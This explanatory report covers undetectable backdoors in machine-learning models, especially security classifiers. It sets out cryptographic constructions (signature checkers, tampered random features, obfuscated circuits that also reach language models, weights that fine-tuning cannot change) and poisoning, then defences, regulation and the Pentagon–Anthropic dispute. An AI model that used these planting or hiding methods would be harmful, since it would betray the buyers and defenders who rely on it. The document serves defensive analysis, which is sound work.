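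The planter chooses a secret list of numbers k. They then draw each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a turn, along with some full turns that make no difference:

cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + k) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Every term changes sign, so the total does too, and the model gives the opposite answer. The proof requires that the original total is never too close to zero.

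The planter's random numbers bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers when measured along the secret direction k. To someone who doesn't know the direction, they look like an ordinary bell curve. Detecting the layers would mean solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible and use as a basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The planter runs the normal training algorithm on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer who checked every other step would find nothing wrong.

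But the key is the same for every input. Anyone who has an input both with and without the key can subtract one from the other to get k, and can then flip the model's answer on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues call this backdoor "highly replicable".

Outsiders may not need to see the backdoor used before they can fool the model. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as effectively as their backdoor does. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. A secret key gives its owner little exclusive power over a model that is this easy to fool.

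Building the backdoor does not take unusual skill. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at an NSA laboratory, built one with two standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. With well-chosen settings, the real key flipped 99.9% to 100% of the model's answers. A random fake key flipped about half, as chance would predict, and six statistical tests found no sign of tampering. The models took at most 128 numbers as input, and the researchers warn that the mathematical guarantee may be meaningless at that size. They add that a defender who keeps logs might notice the same offset in otherwise unrelated inputs.

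Two other constructions from 2026 hide backdoors in more modern networks, but an observer could copy both. Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor works on deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed during training. Adding the key to an input leaves the output almost unchanged, and nobody without the key can feasibly find even one pair of inputs that the model treats as so nearly the same. Even a detector with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing. It is less obvious how this would help an intruder, because they would need a harmless file that differs from the malware by exactly the key.

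Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, edit the weights of finished image classifiers and cover the edits with random noise. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time on three types of network. Across all their tests, ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They prove that nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored model from the same model with only the noise added. A buyer who has the original developer's file could still see that somebody had changed the weights and reject the model for that reason alone.

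### Hidden and locked at once

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a naturally trained model could be both hidden from someone who reads the weights and useless to an observer. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) achieve both by changing what counts as an honest model.

They assume that honest suppliers scramble their models before delivery to protect trade secrets. The scrambling method, indistinguishability obfuscation, ensures that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. An honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit of simple logical operations, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest supplier does the same but adds a backdoor just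 before the scrambling.

To trigger that backdoor, an input must pass two checks on its least significant digits. The first requires a valid signature of the rest of the input, as in the earlier construction. The second requires a secret number s, which the circuit tests by comparing G(s) with a stored value. G is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random number into one twice as long that nobody can efficiently distinguish from a truly random one.

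The second lock makes the proof of hiding work, and the argument has two steps:

- Suppose the stored value is truly random. Almost certainly no s produces it, because there are far more long numbers than short ones. The backdoor can then never open, so the circuit always gives the same answers as the honest one, and the scrambled versions are indistinguishable.
- Now replace the stored value with G(s) for a real secret s. Nobody can efficiently tell that the value has changed, but the planter can now open the lock.

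The signature keeps observers out, since knowing s from one captured input is not enough to sign another.

The proof relies on one-way functions, which most of cryptography already uses, and on indistinguishability obfuscation, which Bogdanov and colleagues describe as "far from practical". It also assumes that honest suppliers scramble their models in the same way, because otherwise a scrambled model would stand out.

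Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method of hiding a backdoor to language models, where a planter might encode the secret number in deliberate spelling mistakes. They do not extend the protection that keeps observers from using the backdoor, because text has no unimportant digits that could hold a signature. They leave that problem to future work. The theory therefore offers a planter the least help with the language models that now search code for flaws.

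| Type of backdoor | Hidden from someone who reads the weights? | Usable by someone who has seen it used? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned trigger | Sometimes, but with no guarantee | Yes |
| Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor | Not proved | No, except by reusing the same input |
| Their random-feature backdoor | Yes, if certain lattice problems are hard | Yes, after a single use |
| Kalavasis and colleagues' obfuscated backdoor | Yes, if practical obfuscation exists and honest suppliers use it | No, except by reusing the same input |

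### The persistence theorem

A planter's key is useless if the buyer's fine-tuning destroys the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a planter can, in principle, prevent this. The planter can convert any neural network into one that gives the same answers but does not change when fine-tuned by gradient descent, the standard method.

The construction puts three copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Changing a weight in the voting unit slightly doesn't matter either, because the copies always agree. Gradient descent decides how to adjust each weight by asking how a tiny change in that weight alone would affect the error:

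new weights = old weights − η·∇ℓ

Here ℓ is the error, ∇ℓ is the list of its sensitivities to each weight, and η is the size of the step. In N′ every sensitivity is exactly zero, so the weights don't change however long the training runs.

This depends on units whose output jumps between 0 and 1. In networks with smoother outputs, a tiny change in one copy could alter the result slightly, and training could use that to adjust the weights. The proof also covers only errors that depend on the model's answers. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step regardless of the answers, and the theorem doesn't rule out damage from this. A buyer would also quickly notice that a model could not learn, and an engineer might notice that it contained three copies of everything.

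Most versions of the signature backdoor already have a less complete kind of persistence that would probably suit a planter better. No ordinary training example contains a valid signature, so the checker always gives the same negative result during fine-tuning. If its last unit outputs zero in that case, its weights have no effect on the error and gradient descent does not change them. The rest of the model learns normally, so the buyer has no reason for suspicion. Whether the random-feature backdoor can survive fine-tuning was an open question in 2022, and Collins and colleagues did not test it.

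### A planter who controls only some of the data

In all these constructions, the planter must do more than supply training examples. The signature backdoor needs an extra component in the model, the random-feature backdoor needs control of the random numbers, and the obfuscated backdoor needs control of the last steps before delivery. A contractor who trains and delivers the model could meet any of these requirements. Someone who contributes to an open-source training library could plant the random-feature backdoor by tampering with the library's random number generator, but few current defences use random Fourier features.

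Someone who uploads poisoned files to a shared platform has none of this control. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) includes a scenario in which such an attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and waits for a victim to train on it. In theory, the attacker could supply signed examples and hope that the model learns to check signatures, but this seems very unlikely to work. Valid and invalid signatures both look like random bits to a model without the checking procedure, so there is no simple pattern to learn.

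The proof that a backdoor can be hidden does not apply to backdoors made by poisoning either. Goldwasser and colleagues think these would probably fail their test of undetectability, because existing methods can find statistical traces of the poisoned examples. Choudhary and colleagues note that poisoning can leave a recognisable pattern in a model's internal activity. A poisoned backdoor may still go unnoticed, but whoever plants it has no guarantee that it will.

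A poisoned model may also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, as some models did in the *CSO-LLM* experiments. Someone could set off such a backdoor without learning the original trigger.

Poisoning can partly restrict who can use a backdoor. For example, the *Jigsaw Puzzle* trigger works best on one author's malware. A capable rival could still use the backdoor by building that author's traits into their own malware.

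Hoffman's third claim is therefore strongest for the attackers with the least access. An attacker who plants a backdoor through public data should expect that anyone who captures the trigger can use it. A contractor with full control of training could do much more to keep others out, at least for classifiers, but would have to use either a visible signature checker or methods that are not yet practical.

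### Stolen keys and disloyal insiders

The proofs hold only if the private key stays secret. A thief who copies it can use the backdoor exactly as the planter does, and the planter may never find out.

Intelligence agencies and their contractors have failed to keep comparable secrets. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of giving WikiLeaks a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker. According to the US Justice Department, the components were meant only for the US government and selected allies.

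The risk that a backdoor's trigger will leak grows with the number of people who know it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 people know a trigger and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in a given year. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 39%.

Signatures can reduce this risk because the people who use the backdoor don't need the key. One office can keep the key on a device that signs approved malware without revealing it. Operators receive finished files that they cannot adapt, whereas with an ordinary trigger, every operator who handles the malware has everything needed to make more. But a signing device doesn't stop an insider who is allowed to use it, or who can get an unapproved file through the approval process.

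If the key leaks, recovering is also difficult. A company can publicly cancel a stolen signing key and issue a new one, but someone who planted a secret backdoor can't announce anything, and the old public key is in every copy of the model. Shutting out the thief would mean delivering new weights to every customer, which a planter who was only briefly a contractor may have no way to do.

Like Juniper's intruders, an intruder at the supplier could replace the backdoor's public key instead of stealing the private one. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof includes a step in which a hypothetical attacker replaces the public key in the model with their own. A real intruder who recognised the signature checker could make the same change and send it out in the next update. Obfuscation would make the checker much harder to find, but an intruder who controls the updates could add a second backdoor.

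## What can buyers, suppliers and states do to limit the damage?

An intruder who controls a supplier's updates can get round most checks that the supplier runs on itself. Buyers therefore need some measures that work even when the supplier is compromised or dishonest.

### Signatures

To sign a release, a supplier computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. The customer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. If anyone has altered even one weight since the signing, the check fails.

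A required signature would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026, unless the attackers had stolen the signing key along with the passwords. It would not have stopped the October attack or SolarWinds, where the supplier's own system signed the malicious release, or XZ, where the attacker had authority to publish. A signature identifies who released a file but does not prove that the file is harmless. In its guidance on AI supply chains, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before publication.

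*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) reported that machine-learning libraries generally did not check the hashes of the data and models they downloaded. Those that did often used MD5, an old method that lets an attacker create two different files with the same hash. The known attack requires preparing both files, so it mainly helps a dishonest supplier, who could get a harmless file approved and then deliver a malicious one.

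A signature should also cover the files that come with the weights, such as the chat template. Some file formats can hold code that runs when somebody loads the model, and the Australian guidance recommends formats that can't. The recommended formats keep a code backdoor out of the model file but don't prevent a backdoor in the weights.

### Records of data and components

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to require both a software bill of materials and an AI bill of materials. The software bill lists the packages in a product, and the AI bill adds the datasets and pre-trained models behind it.

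These lists would have helped thousands of organisations work out whether they had installed the malware in Trivy or LiteLLM, though they would not have kept it out of those projects. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, an accidental flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. When researchers announced it in 2014, at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable. If someone found a backdoor in a popular pre-trained model, vendors with good records could quickly identify every product they had built on it. Buyers could also learn whether two security products contain the same model.

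Suppliers write these records themselves, so a dishonest contractor can leave things out. Even an honest vendor may record only that its samples came from a public malware platform, without knowing that some are poisoned. Methods that track every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development.

The guidance also recommends a registry of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. This would stop an employee from quietly installing an untested download. It would not have helped the team in Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario, who compared the two models and chose the poisoned one because it scored better.

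### Building the product twice

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. Comparing builds would probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the Sunspot malware swapped a source file only on the company's build server, and a second build elsewhere would have produced a different file. SolarWinds has since started building its software in separate environments and comparing the results. The same comparison would have caught the October version of LiteLLM, which came from a look-alike repository.

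Rebuilding XZ from the public source code would have produced a clean program that didn't match the official one, but rebuilding it from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, because the malicious script was in the archive.

Models are harder to reproduce. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so two training runs can end with slightly different weights even if nobody has tampered with either. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training. Repeating the training takes little computing power for a small malware classifier, but for a large language model it could take as much as the original run. If the training data was poisoned, a second run on the same data would produce the same backdoor.

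### Proof that training went as agreed

A buyer can ask a contractor for evidence of how it trained a model. The contractor publishes a hash of the training data in advance, so that it cannot change the data later, and saves the weights as training proceeds. Each step should then follow from the one before:

Wₜ₊₁ = U(Wₜ, dₜ, rₜ)

Here Wₜ is the weights after step t, dₜ is the data used in the next step, rₜ is any random numbers that step needs, and U is the agreed training procedure. The buyer repeats some of the steps and compares the results.

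A buyer can check a contractor's training records by repeating some of the steps. Suppose training takes 100,000 steps and the buyer repeats 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The buyer has only about a 0.004% chance of missing all the cheating if the contractor cheated in 1,000 steps, but about a 95% chance if the contractor cheated in five. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the buyer check the steps that changed the weights most. Other researchers later found ways to forge these records, partly because the buyer has to allow for small rounding differences.

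A cryptographic proof of training would let the buyer check the contractor's work without repeating any of it, and the contractor could keep its data secret. But in a 2024 experiment called Kaizen, producing the proof took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

These methods could catch a contractor who secretly trained the model towards a second goal or added a signature checker. The buyer should also help choose the random numbers, because Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature backdoor is hidden entirely in them. However, if the agreed dataset is poisoned, the proof will only confirm that the contractor trained on it as promised.

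### People and keys

The XZ attacker gained control partly because a tired volunteer needed help. Lohn describes an earlier case, Event-Stream, a JavaScript library with two million downloads a week. Its author grew tired of managing it and handed it to another volunteer, who immediately altered the code to steal Bitcoin. Checking the identity of new maintainers might have deterred both attackers. Paying for a second maintainer might have worked better for XZ, because it would have relieved the pressure the attacker exploited.

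Vetting people doesn't help when an attacker steals a trusted person's account, as happened to Josh Junon. Many projects therefore require a second person to approve each release. That rule failed at LiteLLM in October because the attacker had tokens from two engineers.

Buyers have more influence over contractors than over volunteers. The Australian guidance suggests contracts that allow audits and require plans for continuing the service. It also recommends making sure that suppliers report incidents and giving priority to vendors responsible for critical security functions.

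Replacing every exposed credential at once would probably have prevented the March attack on Trivy, and cancelling one leaked key would have blocked the route into LiteLLM in October. Replacing or cancelling exposed credentials is one of the cheapest measures and needs no knowledge of machine learning. The hard part is knowing which keys exist, so it also helps to use keys that expire within minutes. These measures would not have stopped the XZ attacker, who had legitimate access.

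### A second defence from an unrelated supplier

All these checks can fail, so a buyer should also plan for a backdoor that gets through. A second product can block malware that the first has been trained to ignore, but only if it doesn't have the same blind spot. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, warns that separately trained models may learn the same misleading pattern. He suggests combining models that look at different kinds of evidence, such as a file's contents and its behaviour when it runs.

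He also describes a design that Microsoft uses for three of the models in its antivirus service. A monotonic classifier learns only signs that a file is malicious, so adding something to a file can never make it look safer:

score(file + addition) ≥ score(file)

A malware classifier can be designed so that adding content to a file never makes the file look safer. This prevents attackers from disguising malware with pieces of harmless software, as Skylight did to get past Cylance's product. It should also block many triggers planted through poisoned training data, since these usually work by adding something that the model associates with harmless files. However, the design makes the classifier less accurate, and a contractor who controls the training could ignore the rule.

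Buying from more suppliers reduces shared failures but gives attackers more ways into the network. To get malware past several products that can each block it, attackers need a model backdoor in all of them, which becomes less likely with each added supplier if each is compromised independently of the others. A code backdoor in any one product is enough to break into the network, so each added supplier makes a break-in more likely.

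| Products in use | Chance that all of them ignore the malware | Chance that at least one lets attackers in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

The middle column is too optimistic if the products share a model, and the last column applies only if every product has wide access to the network. A buyer can get most of the benefit at less risk by giving the second product very little access. For example, that product could examine copies of files on an isolated machine and be able only to raise an alarm.

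A government faces a similar choice across its agencies. If each supplier has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, splitting a thousand agencies evenly among ten suppliers instead of using one raises the chance of at least one compromise from 1% to 9.6%. However, each compromise would expose only a hundred agencies. Extra products also cost money and raise more false alarms. The Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts that running several models may be impractical where the risk is low.

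### Limits, human review and a way to run without the model

Ordinary code between an automated defence's model and the network could limit which actions the system takes. It could let the system isolate a machine but never reconnect one, which would stop the sabotage Hoffman imagined, in which a response system connects an infected machine to others. The code could also cap the number of machines the system changes in an hour. Vendors can limit accidents by sending each update to a small group of customers first, which would have greatly reduced the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024.

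None of these limits help when the backdoor makes the defence do nothing. A detector that ignores an intruder takes no action that would require permission, and a trial with a small group won't reveal a backdoor if nobody in the group uses the trigger.

Human review of patches doesn't help when a scanner omits a flaw, and it is slow. If checking each patch took half an hour, reviewing patches for the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Project Glasswing's first partners found would take over 5,000 hours, or nearly three years for one full-time reviewer. Reviewers with that much work may approve patches that merely look right, so they should also run tests and have an unrelated model search the patched code for new flaws.

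Finally, an organisation needs a way to keep working if it has to turn the model off. Without one, an organisation that finds a backdoor must choose between a defence it can't trust and no defence. Hoffman recommends asking whether a system can "fail gracefully", meaning that its failure does not cause catastrophic harm to whatever depends on it. An organisation could prepare by keeping an older approved model, a list of known malware and an isolated environment for testing files, and by rehearsing the switch. Anthropic's customers had to make such a switch without warning in June 2026. Hoffman thinks some failures would be so serious that defenders should avoid depending on the system in the first place.

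### Official advice and rules

The Australian guidance appeared in October 2025 and was updated in March 2026. The US National Security Agency endorsed it, along with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. It recommends many of the measures above but leaves each organisation to decide which to adopt.

The guidance suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, because this can disrupt tampering. That may work against a simple backdoor, but researchers have recently built others that activate only when the buyer fine-tunes or compresses the model.

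In broader advice from 2021, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center told organisations to set minimum security standards in contracts and to diversify their suppliers, because a single source is a single point of failure.

In January 2026 the White House budget office loosened the rules for software suppliers by withdrawing a requirement that they sign a standard statement about how securely they develop their products. Federal agencies now decide what evidence to ask for, which can include a bill of materials. By contrast, Congress told the Pentagon in December 2025 to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as poisoned data.

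Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027, they must also check the components they take from others and keep a software bill of materials, though the law doesn't explicitly require them to list training data. Intrusion detection systems will need an outside assessment, while antivirus makers can assess their own products if they follow approved standards.

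The EU's AI Act mentions poisoned data and models only in its requirements for high-risk systems. Its introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so many AI-based defences will probably fall outside those requirements.

### What became of Lohn's proposals

Lohn made ten proposals to the US government in 2021. His proposals for research or advice have made the most progress. He wanted more competitions to detect tampered models. The TrojAI programme, which then covered only simple image models, later expanded to language models and malware detectors. The allied guidance now recommends the kind of inventory he proposed, covering data and models as well as code. He also wanted government teams to practise attacking AI systems, and bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute now do some of this work.

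Lohn's proposals that needed money or international agreement have made less progress. He wanted a shared repository of models, data and libraries that experts had already checked. Under the guidance, each organisation keeps its own registry instead, so many may have to repeat the same tests. A shared repository would save work, but a backdoor planted in it could reach every organisation that used it.

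He asked Congress to consider grants for securing machine-learning libraries and identifying trusted contributors. The LiteLLM attacks suggest that basic security is still weak in at least some widely used projects. He also wanted the United States to remain the main source of shared AI resources, but developers now rely heavily on other sources, as the many models built on Alibaba's Qwen family show. He proposed international talks on which AI systems should be off-limits, starting with data and models for self-driving cars, but this has not led to an agreed list.

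### Excluding a supplier: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A buyer that distrusts a supplier can stop using its products. US law gives the Pentagon two powers to exclude suppliers that put its systems at risk, and in March 2026 it used both against Anthropic. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this as the first public use of such powers against an American company. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

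The government's argument was about a vendor's power over its own model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in a memo that the department would have to operate a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on.

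Anthropic replied that it has no access to Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The installed models don't change, and Anthropic cannot alter them, shut them down or see what users ask them. A new version is a completely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

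The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version before delivering it and that the Pentagon's tests might not catch this. Experiments on model backdoors support the second point, since ordinary tests rarely reveal a hidden trigger. But those tests have the same weakness with any supplier's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, and its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

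Judge Rita Lin rejected that reason on 27 August. The law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model. She also found that the Pentagon had not properly considered less intrusive measures, which the law requires it to do, and that it had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), under a different law that covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority called this a "certainty" and not just a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the designation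 "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

The two rulings do not conflict because they interpret different laws. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing. The designation under the second law was still in force then.

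A law that ignores motive would be useful against a real saboteur, because a buyer could rarely prove what a supplier intended. But it also gives suppliers a reason to say less about their models, because a company that discloses what it has trained a model to refuse, instead of hiding it, provides the evidence for its own exclusion.

Excluding suppliers also works only when the buyer suspects the right one. Few customers would have thought to exclude SolarWinds, XZ Utils or Trivy before attackers compromised them.

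### Restraint between states

States could also agree not to plant such backdoors. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts recommended that states take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains and seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". The General Assembly then called on all states to follow the group's recommendations. The recommendations are voluntary, and the one on supply chains does not explicitly forbid states from planting backdoors themselves.

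In 2019 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and other experts, proposed a more direct rule that nobody should tamper with products in development or production if this could substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. The commission allowed spies to tamper with a small number of individual devices, so its rule would seem to forbid a backdoor in a popular pre-trained model, but perhaps not one in a model built for a single military network.

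Other proposals accept that states will carry out such operations and try to make them less dangerous. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) argues that states should test their tools, limit automatic targeting and prevent criminals from using the access they create. An ordinary poisoned trigger would not keep criminals out, but a backdoor that checks a signature would come much closer.

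Hoffman worried most about escalation. A state that wants to defeat a rival's machine-learning defences may have to enter the rival's networks, or those of its suppliers, long before any conflict. Protecting a model against one attack can leave it open to another, so the rival has a reason to do the same to learn which attack to prepare for. Each side may see the other's intrusion as preparation for war, even if it was defensive.

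In a crisis, a backdoor could push both sides to act quickly. A state that discovers tampering in its training process may not be able to tell whether its defences still work, so it may strike first. The state that planted the backdoor may want to use it before the other side retrains the model. Hoffman adds that a third party could exploit sabotaged defences to attack critical infrastructure and set off a crisis neither state wanted.

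He acknowledges that cyber operations have rarely provoked a forceful response, and that some scholars think this competition limits itself. The US response to SolarWinds in 2021, which was to impose sanctions on Russia and expel ten diplomats, fits that view. But SolarWinds was an espionage operation discovered in peacetime, so it is weak evidence of how a state would react if it found its defences sabotaged during a military crisis.

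Hoffman proposes that rivals explain their intentions to each other and explore mutual limits on the most destabilising operations. One objection is that nobody could check whether they were keeping to those limits, because no scanner can show that a model is free of backdoors. Even when investigators find a backdoor, they may not learn who planted it. The people behind the XZ attack, for example, are still unidentified.

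A state wrongly suspected of planting a backdoor would also struggle to clear itself. Suspicion about the NSA's elliptic curves lasted for years, and the evidence that eased it came from a private company's AI model, not from the agency.

States may find it easier to agree on what to do after somebody discovers a backdoor, such as answering questions and helping to repair the affected systems. Other states could at least see whether a government did these things. But the most useful help would be to reveal the trigger, and doing so would come close to admitting to having planted the backdoor.
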